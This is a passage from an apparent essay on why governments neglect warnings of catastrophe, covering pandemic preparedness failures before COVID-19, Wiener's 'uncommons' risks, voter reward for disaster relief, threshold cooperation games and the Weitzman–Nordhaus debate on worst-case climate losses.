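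Most planners worried more about influenza. By 2005 a bird flu called H5N1 had killed about half of the people known to have caught it, though it hardly ever spread between people. That November President George W. Bush launched a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. He got about $6 billion, mostly for drugs, vaccines and the means to make more of them. A different influenza, H1N1, caused the 2009 pandemic, which proved mild. Even so, vaccine became plentiful in the United States only after the autumn wave had peaked.

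In September 2019 an independent watchdog set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank published its first report. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) gives the estimated costs in this table:

| Outbreak | Deaths | Cost | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | 774 | Over $40 billion | Rewrote the International Health Regulations |
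| H1N1, 2009 | 150,000–575,000 in the first year | $45–55 billion | Commissioned reviews |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014–16 | About 11,300 | $53 billion | Gave WHO an emergencies programme |

The Board warned of a "very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people and wiping out nearly 5% of the world economy. It calculated the number of deaths by scaling up the 1918 influenza to today's population, to illustrate how bad a pandemic could be, and did not predict when one would happen. It also reviewed expert advice given after H1N1 and Ebola, and found that governments had carried out much of it badly or not at all. For example, the leaders of the G7 countries had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries prepare, but had never monitored whether they kept that promise.

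The Board set its first targets for September 2020. COVID-19 appeared about three months after the report.

### What Britain rehearsed in Exercise Cygnus

On 18 October 2016, more than 950 British officials, health workers and emergency planners began a three-day exercise called Cygnus, which Ebola had delayed. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) describes the scenario as an influenza pandemic in its seventh week, expected to affect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. A vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived. Participants worked from their usual offices, while ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee.

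Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local planners doubted that social care could take them. Local services could not cope with the number of dead. Nobody had an overview of the plans, and some relied on organisations that no longer existed. The evaluators concluded that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

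Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 UK simulation of an influenza pandemic, produced 22 lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) reports that by January 2020 officials had drafted an emergency bill and done some of the work on managing excess deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care or updated the 2011 national pandemic strategy. In June 2020, after the first wave had peaked, they had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons.

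Officials blamed the delay to the pandemic work on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union, which had diverted their staff. Ministers told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had also helped, because it left the government with 15,000 extra staff and larger stocks of medicines. Both accounts are credible, but the pandemic work was already two years behind schedule, and the Inquiry concluded that it would have missed its deadline anyway.

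Keeping the findings secret removed one source of pressure to act on them. The chief medical officer, Sally Davies, told a conference in Doha that November that "we could not cope with the excess bodies", the New Statesman later reported. But the public did not see the full findings until someone leaked them in May 2020.

Implementing all 22 lessons would have helped, though probably less than people assume, because they were about living with influenza. The 2011 strategy expected healthy people to carry on as normal, and officials summed it up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They had reason to concentrate on influenza, which had caused all the fast-moving pandemics of the previous hundred years. But Britain had a separate programme for rare and deadly infections, which routinely used testing, contact tracing and isolation. The Inquiry found that nobody had combined the two programmes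 or planned to use these measures nationwide. The Department of Health had even paused its work on quarantine in East Asia, in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise".

### What the United States rehearsed in Crimson Contagion

The American exercise came much closer to the event. From 13 to 16 August 2019, 19 federal agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals responded to an influenza that tourists had carried home from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans would fall ill and 586,000 would die. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the exercise, and HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found failures in three areas:

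- **Authority.** HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to give other departments tasks. Participants were confused about who did what.
- **Money.** HHS would need more than $10 billion at once for vaccines and other supplies. It did not have it and would have to ask Congress.
- **Supplies.** The country could not make enough masks, syringes, drugs or vaccines, and in a pandemic it would be competing with every other country to import them.

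HHS fixed very little of this in time. The official in charge signed the covering letter on 9 December 2019, and the report is dated January 2020. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons.

It would be unfair to blame the disaster on what officials did after August, because four months is too short to build a mask industry and the problems were much older. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 exercises for biological emergencies that federal agencies held jointly between 2009 and 2019. The agencies did not routinely compare the results to find out why the same weaknesses kept recurring. British exercises between 2003 and 2016 also repeatedly raised the same issues.

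Both exercises skipped the early weeks, when officials would have to decide on little evidence whether to take drastic measures. Cygnus began in week seven of the pandemic, and Crimson Contagion began 47 days after the first American case, which is also week seven. Officials in both countries therefore rehearsed coping with a disease that had already escaped containment.

### Panic and neglect

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board blamed "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily when a disease frightens them and forget about it once the threat subsides.

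The United States increased funding for health emergencies after a crisis, then let it shrink. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave states and cities about $940 million a year to prepare for health emergencies. By 2019 this had fallen to about $675 million, before adjusting for inflation. A similar fund for hospitals fell from about $515 million to $265 million. When Ebola broke out, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. When Zika arrived two years later, Congress was slow to provide more, so officials took about $590 million from other programmes, mostly Ebola funds.

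Stockpiles also shrank. In 2009 the United States gave out about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect health workers, from its national stockpile. The stockpile's managers never replaced most of them, and spent much of their limited budget on protection against anthrax and smallpox. In early 2020 they had about 12 million usable N95s. The Department of Health and Human Services thought the country might need 3.5 billion in a year of severe pandemic, or nearly 10 million a day, so the stockpile held little more than one day's supply. In Britain the *Guardian* found that the value of the pandemic stockpile had fallen from £831 million in 2013 to £506 million in 2019. The health department's top civil servant told the Inquiry that the country never ran out of protective equipment nationally, but that some places ran short.

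Some of this neglect is understandable. Masks expire. Politicians get little credit when a disaster does not happen, and they can be blamed for preparing. In 2009 the French health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of H1N1 vaccine, and fewer than a tenth of the French population was vaccinated. Her critics treated the purchase as a scandal, and her successors let the country's stock of masks run down.

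But the sums were small. The Board wanted governments to pay $100 million a year into WHO's emergency fund. By its own figures, SARS had cost the world $40 billion, as much as 400 years of those payments.

### The index that ranked America first

In October 2019 researchers at two American organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The average was about 40, and the index concluded that no country was fully prepared.

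*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) found only a weak correlation between countries' scores on the index and their COVID-19 deaths, and countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, not fewer. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022), most published studies agreed that the index had failed its first real test.

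Later work found more support for the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, measured the correlation between countries' scores and their deaths per head, on a scale from −1 to 1, for Britain and the larger EU countries at several dates. Early in the pandemic it was 0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths per head. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer deaths, as the index's makers would have hoped. One likely reason for the early result is that the virus first reached countries with many international travellers, which tend to be rich and have high scores.

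Rich countries also have older populations and record deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for both differences. After those corrections, each 10% increase in a country's preparedness score was associated with a death rate about 10% lower after 300 days, though the uncertainty range ran from no difference to nearly 20% lower.

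The index therefore had limited predictive power, and it was badly wrong about the country it ranked first. It measured what governments could do, but had no good way to measure whether leaders would do it or people would cooperate. A large 2022 study in *The Lancet* found that infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another, but did not differ meaningfully with preparedness scores.

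### Weeks lost in early 2020

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of a new disease in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). Police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors for discussing it, and the Chinese government did not confirm that it spread between people until 20 January. WHO declared an international emergency ten days later.

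Most Western governments then did little for several weeks. An independent panel appointed by WHO called February 2020 "a lost month". The CDC sent out test kits that did not work, and regulators kept other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of February. The Senate committee's Democratic majority concluded in a report that the Trump administration's early actions did not reflect the severity of the crisis. They were Trump's political opponents, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* is just as harsh about British governments of several parties, describing their response as "too little, too late".

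Delay was harmful because cases were doubling every few days. In *Covid Inquiry*, Dunton (2025) reports the Inquiry's finding that locking England down one week earlier, on 16 March instead of 23 March, could have saved more than 20,000 lives. The reasoning is that fewer people would have been infectious when restrictions began. The number is uncertain because it comes from a model that depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved.

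### Lockdowns and vaccines

Once governments did act, they went much further than their plans. In its 2019 guidance for influenza pandemics, WHO had advised against ever quarantining people exposed to the disease. When China shut off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, WHO's representative in Beijing said that trying to contain a city of 11 million people was "new to science". By early April about half the world's population was under orders or official advice to stay at home.

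Many frightened people changed their behaviour within days, before most governments required it. Using phone data, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that visits to American businesses fell by 60% in the spring of 2020, and that legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall.

Experts still disagree about whether the benefits of lockdowns outweighed the lost schooling and income. Sweden never ordered its people to stay at home, and over three years it had one of the lowest rates of excess death in Europe, although in 2020 it did much worse than Norway and Finland. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry finds that lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives, but that they became inevitable only because governments had failed to act earlier.

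Vaccines were the greatest success. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. On 8 December, 332 days later, a nurse in Coventry gave the first dose of an approved and fully tested vaccine. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

Vaccines were the part of the response for which people had prepared best. After SARS and MERS, researchers had studied the spike that coronaviruses use to enter cells and had worked out how to hold it in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. In 2017, governments and charities founded a coalition to fund vaccines against epidemic diseases. The American government then spent more than $10 billion on developing and buying COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccination prevented about 20 million deaths in its first year. But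 the poorest countries had to wait 17 months for vaccines to reach them.

### Countries that had learned from SARS and MERS

In 2015 a traveller brought MERS, another coronavirus disease, to South Korea, where it infected 186 people and killed 38. The government handled the outbreak badly, and afterwards hired more disease investigators and changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. South Korea and the United States confirmed their first COVID-19 cases within a day of each other. By early March 2020, South Korea had tested more than 100,000 people and the United States a few thousand at most. Taiwan had set up a national command centre after SARS, and on 31 December 2019 its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers.

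| Country | Rank in the 2019 index | Reported deaths by the end of 2020 | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | About 350,000 | 1,060 |
| Britain | 2 | About 73,500 | 1,100 |
| South Korea | 9 | About 900 | 18 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 25 | 5 |
| Taiwan | Not ranked | 7 | 0.3 |

Experience with SARS, an earlier coronavirus, clearly helped, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. New Zealand had no SARS outbreak and did very well, though it had the advantage of being a remote island nation. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, and Ontario responded by stockpiling 55 million N95 masks. It then let nearly all of them expire, so it had to compete for masks with everyone else in 2020. Hong Kong, which SARS had hit hard, kept COVID-19 out for two years but vaccinated too few of its old people. When the more contagious Omicron variant arrived, about 9,000 people died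 there in early 2022.

South Korea and Taiwan had learned from recent, frightening outbreaks at home. Britain could have learned the same lessons from South Korea's outbreak without having one of its own. Its officials had started to do so, but they put the work on hold.

### How many people died

The best measure of the toll is excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above what would have been normal. It includes people who died of COVID-19 without being tested and people who died because hospitals were full. In 2022 WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 (range 13.3 to 16.6 million), while governments had reported only 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for those years. *The Economist*'s model, which covers a longer period, estimates about 27 million excess deaths.

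By this measure the United States was far from the worst. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* (2022) notes that Russia, Mexico, India and many countries in eastern Europe and Latin America had more excess deaths per head, while New Zealand had fewer deaths than in a normal year. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, finds that among selected countries with detailed death records, richer ones generally had lower excess mortality, and adjusting for age hardly changes the ranking.

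Rich countries' preparations failed even though COVID-19 was much milder than the pandemic the Board had described. WHO's figure for deaths amounts to about 0.2% of the world's population, while the 1918 influenza may have killed 2.8%.

### What governments have done since

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board wrote in *A World in Disorder* (2020) that the world had never been "so clearly forewarned" of a devastating pandemic. A year later, the Board saw "scant evidence" that people were learning the right lessons, according to the South China Morning Post's *Covid-19 lessons not being learned, says global body that predicted pandemic* (2021).

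On 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It does not bind any country yet, because countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify it. The United States left WHO in January 2026 and will not be among them.

Under the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), poorer countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic data from new outbreaks in return for a guaranteed share of vaccines and drugs. Companies that take part would make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which germs the system should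 cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how to set up an advisory group. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, while one of the agreement's architects warned that month against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If governments meet it, they will have taken more than seven years after COVID-19 emerged to finish this agreement, compared with the two years they took after SARS to agree on new binding rules.

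Countries moved faster on a smaller reform. In 2024 they agreed to amend the International Health Regulations, and the amendments came into force for most of them in September 2025. But the American government rejected the amendments, and in August 2025 it cancelled nearly $500 million of research on mRNA vaccines, the type that had arrived first in 2020.

In its final assessment, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (May 2026), the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board concludes that "the world is not safer from pandemics". New programmes have improved some things, but the Board thinks that growing travel, environmental damage and political division have outweighed those improvements. Development aid has also fallen to levels last seen in 2009. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread in Africa, vaccines took almost two years to reach the poorest countries affected,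 longer than COVID-19 vaccines had taken. The Board, whose own mandate ends this year, asked governments to create a permanent, independent monitor of pandemic risk.

### The five questions

1. **When was the first credible warning?** Experts had warned of new pandemics for decades. For coronaviruses the warning was SARS in 2003, which the Hong Kong microbiologists spelled out in 2007, so the lead time was 12 to 17 years.
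2. **When was the first binding action?** Governments adopted the revised International Health Regulations in 2005, two years after SARS, and they came into force in 2007. But the Board found that only a third of countries had the required capacities in 2018.
3. **Was harm visible by then?** SARS had killed hundreds of people, and later outbreaks killed many more. Each round of preparation was a reaction to the last outbreak, though it was preventive with respect to COVID-19.
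4. **Was the action enough?** No, with the large exception of vaccine research. South Korea and Taiwan show that better preparation was possible with the knowledge available at the time.
5. **Did it last?** Mostly not. Governments let budgets and stockpiles shrink after each scare, and on the Board's evidence they are doing so again.

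## Why rare catastrophes are neglected

Epidemics come often enough to remind governments to prepare, even if the lesson fades. Other dangers are so rare that nobody alive has seen one, or so large that few people would survive to learn from one. In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues that people misperceive and mismanage such dangers for reasons other than the usual conflict between private and common interests.

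### Commons and uncommons

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource. Each fishing crew gains from one more catch, but everyone shares the loss, so the stock can collapse. Because the crews can see their catches shrinking year after year, some agree on quotas before the fish are gone. Wiener notes that societies can overcome such tragedies if they learn from experience to act together.

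People can learn little from experience about the rare catastrophes that Wiener calls uncommons risks. Even a country with no rivals and no selfish citizens could neglect such a risk because the disaster had never happened. Rivalry makes nuclear war even harder to address, since opposing governments have to cooperate against a disaster that none of them has been through.

Wiener attributes the neglect partly to an "unavailability heuristic". Psychologists had already described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an example from Yudkowsky (2008), most people guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter. Similarly, a disaster with no remembered examples feels impossible. *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Arithmetic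 of Compassion, 2019) quotes the writer Bryan Walsh as saying that people treat such threats "as unreal" whatever the statistics show.

The dangers that people neglect most are both rare and hard to picture. Rarity alone does not explain the neglect, because people severely overestimate many rare causes of death, such as tornadoes, which kill few people but are memorable on television. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) calls dangers that are both rare and hard to picture "virgin risks", and suggests that people notice the tiny probability and stop before considering the size of the loss.

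A vivid description can cause the opposite mistake. Berger and colleagues describe an experiment in which law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. The students offered more to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk than a 1-in-a-million risk when the description was unemotional, but about the same for both when it was gruesome.

Wiener's next cause is "mass numbing", in which concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Answers to hypothetical questions about birds are weak evidence about human lives, but Paul Slovic and colleagues found a similar effect with refugees. People valued saving 4,500 lives less when the refugee camp was larger.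 If this is how people usually react, a disaster that could kill billions will get only a little more attention than one that could kill millions.

The last cause is "underdeterrence", when the threat of blame is too weak to make people careful. Courts and voters can punish carelessness only if they survive the disaster. A company also can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. In *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) argue for relying more on legal liability and less on government regulators. That could work for an oil spill like BP's in 2010, since BP survived to pay. It would work worst for the largest disasters, and not at all for one that destroyed the courts.

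People who might cause such a disaster have another reason to be careful, because they could die in it. But they would be weighing only their own lives, and they may accept a risk they think is small if the reward is large enough.

### Experts, the public and risky precautions

Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. The opposite is often true of dangers people have experienced. In the 1970s, for example, toxic chemicals seeped into homes at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. Public alarm forced the federal government to move the residents and spend huge sums on cleaning up toxic sites, although Berger and colleagues write that no conclusive evidence links the waste to lasting illness.

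His argument fits the asteroid search well but nuclear war badly. In June 1982, up to a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons. They had never lived through a nuclear war, but they had seen photographs of Hiroshima.

Experts in risk can neglect it too. Kunreuther (2009), in *Commentary on Terrorism and Risk Communication*, points out that most American commercial insurers kept covering terrorism without charging for it even after the first attack on the World Trade Center, in 1993. The experts who worry are usually those who study the particular danger, and they have to explain it to people who find the numbers meaningless. In one experiment that Kunreuther helped run, people could not distinguish a chemical plant with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe from one with a 1 in a million chance.

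Wiener also warns that precautions can create new risks, possibly catastrophic ones. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. The American generals who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb were proposing a precaution that could itself have been catastrophic.

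### What American voters reward

Politicians may neglect a danger they understand if preparing for it wins no votes. Healy and Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), tested this with floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural disasters. For nearly every American county, they compared disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences and earthquake planning.

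Healy and Malhotra measured how each county's vote changed as its own spending changed, after removing the national swing at each election. They did not simply compare counties with each other because rich, Republican or flood-prone counties differ from others in many ways, which would make the results misleading. They also adjusted for each county's previous vote for the president's party, because the government sent more relief to its supporters.

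American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that, nationwide, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Government spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

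Preparedness was much the better investment. An extra 1% on preparedness over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that it prevented $49.4 million of damage in the next term:

$49.4 million / $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar

Flood defences last longer than one term of office. After allowing for 4% interest and 6% wear a year, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar spent. The margin of error is wide, with the first-term saving alone anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next one would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

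Voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness, possibly because they rewarded only money that went directly to individuals, and not, for example, grants for clearing debris. Hardly any preparedness money goes to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward it if it did. Short memories don't obviously explain the difference, since relief paid early in a term won about as many votes as relief paid just before an election.

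A disaster can make people take a threat more seriously for a while, even in places it didn't hit. Experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control only in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded much of New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

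Other research is more encouraging about voters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study, argues that legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who found that opposition comes from poor information about the benefits rather than lack of experience with disasters. These findings are compatible with the election results. People may favour flood defences when a researcher asks but hear nothing about them before they vote, because levees that hold get little news coverage.

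In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) argues that each government and generation may leave the risk of nuclear war to the next, though catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nobody acts. If the risk were 1% a year, a president would face about a 4% chance of war in a four-year term and might reasonably hope to leave office before one happened, but the chance over a century would be 63%.

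### Games with a threshold

Groups can also fail when everyone understands the danger, as economists and biologists have shown with games played for real money. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each student in groups of six €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to the others. Everyone kept what they had left if the group raised €120, but they all risked losing it if the group fell short. The researchers tested ten groups at each of three levels of risk.

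| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Average left per student if nobody paid | Left per student if all paid equally | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the students did better on average by keeping their money, although people often cite all three results as failures of cooperation. The result at 90% is the troubling one, because half the groups fell short even though paying would have left everyone five times better off on average.

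Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, made the game more like a negotiation by having 400 German students, in groups of ten, each propose a group target and pledge a contribution before paying. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Some groups instead faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20. Others faced an uncertain threshold, which a spinning wheel set between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had paid.

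| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about where it would begin ruined it. The difference comes from what one more chip is worth to its buyer. With a known threshold of 150 and 149 chips already in, the last chip saves its buyer €15. With a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Adding the €0.05 bonus, a €1 chip returns only €0.20 to its buyer, although it is worth €2 to the group as a whole. If everyone had bought all 20 chips, each would have finished with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

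Students facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the others and pledged slightly more, but gave about half of what they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in climate talks, where governments agree on a goal and then pledge too little to meet it. They recommend changing the incentives, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did, instead of relying on fear of a threshold nobody can locate.

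*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups in another game did better when players could tell each other how they felt about their prospects, though committed free riders ignored these messages. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later experiment by Milinski's team, in which players cooperated less when the reward came weeks later, and less still when it went to future generations.

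Each student risked only €15, whereas a government may risk a city, so the success rates are little evidence of how often real negotiations will succeed. Countries also differ in wealth and power, and their talks last for years. But the games do isolate a cause of failure. The students knew the odds, faced the danger within the hour and were under no pressure from lobbyists, yet an unknown threshold was enough to make them fail. Better public understanding would therefore not prevent every case of neglect.

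### Weitzman and Nordhaus on the worst case

Cost-benefit analysis ought to correct for these habits, because it multiplies each loss by its probability, however hard the loss is to imagine. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some dangers the worst cases could dominate the sum. He had reviewed 22 climate studies and saw a small but significant chance that the world would warm by 10 or even 20°C. Rendall's *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017) recounts the debate that followed.

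Analysts can usually ignore the very worst outcomes, because probabilities shrink faster than losses grow. Suppose that each time the loss doubles, its probability falls to a tenth:

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/20 + 4 × 1/200 + … = 0.625

The later terms hardly matter. Now suppose the probability only halves each time:

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/8 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For some risks, this sum grows without limit as an analyst includes more extreme outcomes, and the outcomes left out always add more than those included. Statisticians say such a distribution has a fat tail. Weitzman thought climate risk might have one, because scientists have too few observations of extreme warming to rule it out. His "dismal theorem" showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss is infinite.

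William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that a catastrophe on this scale would need several unlikely things to happen together. The climate would have to be improbably sensitive to greenhouse gases, the damage improbably high, and scientists and governments would have to remain improbably complacent as the danger signs mounted. He also warned that people who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety", since they can imagine countless ways for the world to end.

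If a catastrophe counted as an infinite loss, comparing expected losses would be useless, because every policy with any chance of causing one would come out equally bad. Cutting emissions might conceivably cause a depression, then militarist governments and a nuclear war, so it would rank no better than raising them. Rendall argues that Weitzman meant only that the loss could be enormous, in which case probabilities still matter and raising emissions is clearly more dangerous.

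Weitzman's better argument compared climate policy to fire insurance, and Rendall puts numbers on it. One adviser tells you that your house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another says 1 in 1,000. Insurance costs $200 and would pay $500,000. You think the first adviser is more likely to be right, by 60% to 40%. On that adviser's odds the policy is worth only $50, but you have to count both:

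0.6 × (0.0001 × $500,000) + 0.4 × (0.001 × $500,000) = $230

The insurance is worth buying even though the adviser you find more credible would advise against it. This argument does not depend on infinities, and it holds even if the worst case is less likely than Weitzman feared.

Warming of 20°C is probably a remote prospect, since the IPCC judged in 2021 that each doubling of carbon dioxide was very likely to cause between 2 and 5°C of warming. Nordhaus was less convincing when he expected governments to respond to danger signs. They have had such signs since at least 1988, yet carbon dioxide emissions are at a record high. He may still be right about a much worse emergency, which would presumably frighten people more, but because the oceans warm slowly, the world would by then be committed to further damage.

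### When neglect is reasonable

No government can act on every warning. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that societies should often reduce a catastrophic risk only until further safety costs more than it is worth, rather than try to eliminate it. False alarms also do harm. If officials evacuate an island whenever a disastrous hurricane is 5% likely, about 19 in 20 evacuations will prove unnecessary, and residents may ignore the order when they do need to leave.

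Choosing which warnings to act on is difficult even for someone who takes them seriously. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner considered a long list of threats and concentrated on four: asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and an accident in a particle accelerator. He set aside natural pandemics as too small to count and superintelligent machines as too far off. Reviewing the book in *The Big One*, Parson (2007) agreed that all four deserved more attention but doubted that Posner's cost-benefit method could handle them consistently.

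Some physicists had wondered whether colliding atoms in a particle accelerator could create a "strangelet", a particle that would convert everything it touched until the whole Earth was a ball about 100 metres across. Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven, near New York, in 2000, a team there calculated an upper limit on the risk. Its main figure was 1 in 500,000 a year, but other assumptions gave 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500 billion. With six billion people alive, those limits correspond to 12,000, 120,000 or 0.012 expected deaths a year. Because the result can change ten-million-fold with the assumptions, a government can't use it to decide how much to spend.

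Asteroid impacts are hard to imagine, but astronomers can estimate the risk by counting craters and tracking orbits. Cheap asteroid surveys and pandemic reserves were worth the money by an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, even without assuming infinite losses, so neglecting them was a mistake. Neglecting a danger is more reasonable when nobody can describe a plausible way for it to happen, or when the only known precaution is about as dangerous as the threat.

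Uncertainty alone is little reason to act early, since people can often wait and learn more. Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early is that the first disaster would be too large for people to learn from experience. They can still study the threat beforehand, which usually costs far less than preventing it. For example, physicists strengthened the theoretical case against strangelets within a few years, and astronomers ruled out a collision with nearly all the largest asteroids for the next century.

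## How the cases compare with one another and with wider samples of warnings

People have dealt well enough with ozone depletion, fallout from nuclear tests, laboratory accidents with recombinant DNA, and the largest asteroids, but not with climate change, the nuclear arms race or pandemics. The table gives the answers to the five questions for each case, along with four features that might explain the difference.

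| | Ozone | Climate | Atomic control, 1946 | Nuclear treaties | Recombinant DNA | Asteroids | Pandemics before COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1974 | 1965 | 1945 | 1945 | 1973 | 1980 | 2003 |
| First binding action | 1978 | 1990 | None | 1963 | 1975 | 1998 | 2005 |
| Harm visible by then? | No | Hardly | Yes, from the bombs | From fallout | No | Only on Jupiter | Yes, from SARS |
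| Was it enough? | Yes, once strengthened | No | No | For fallout, not for war | For accidents | For the largest | No, except vaccine research |
| Did it last? | So far | In part | Nothing to keep | Test ban yes, arsenal limits no | As long as planned | Results yes, funding unsure | Mostly not |
| Key actors | US, Europe and a few companies | Nearly every country | Two governments | Mainly two governments | A few laboratories and one funder | One agency | Every government |
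| Substitutes | Within a few years | Expensive until recently | None | Underground tests, but nothing for arsenals | Weakened bacteria | Not needed | Not needed |
| Checking on others | Fairly easy | Fairly easy for fossil fuels | Very hard | Easy for tests in the air, hard for warheads | Easy where people published | Not needed | Possible but rare |
| Who bore the cost | Chemical companies and their customers | Energy users and fuel producers | Both governments, in security | Both armed forces | Researchers | American taxpayers | Taxpayers |

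### Patterns and exceptions

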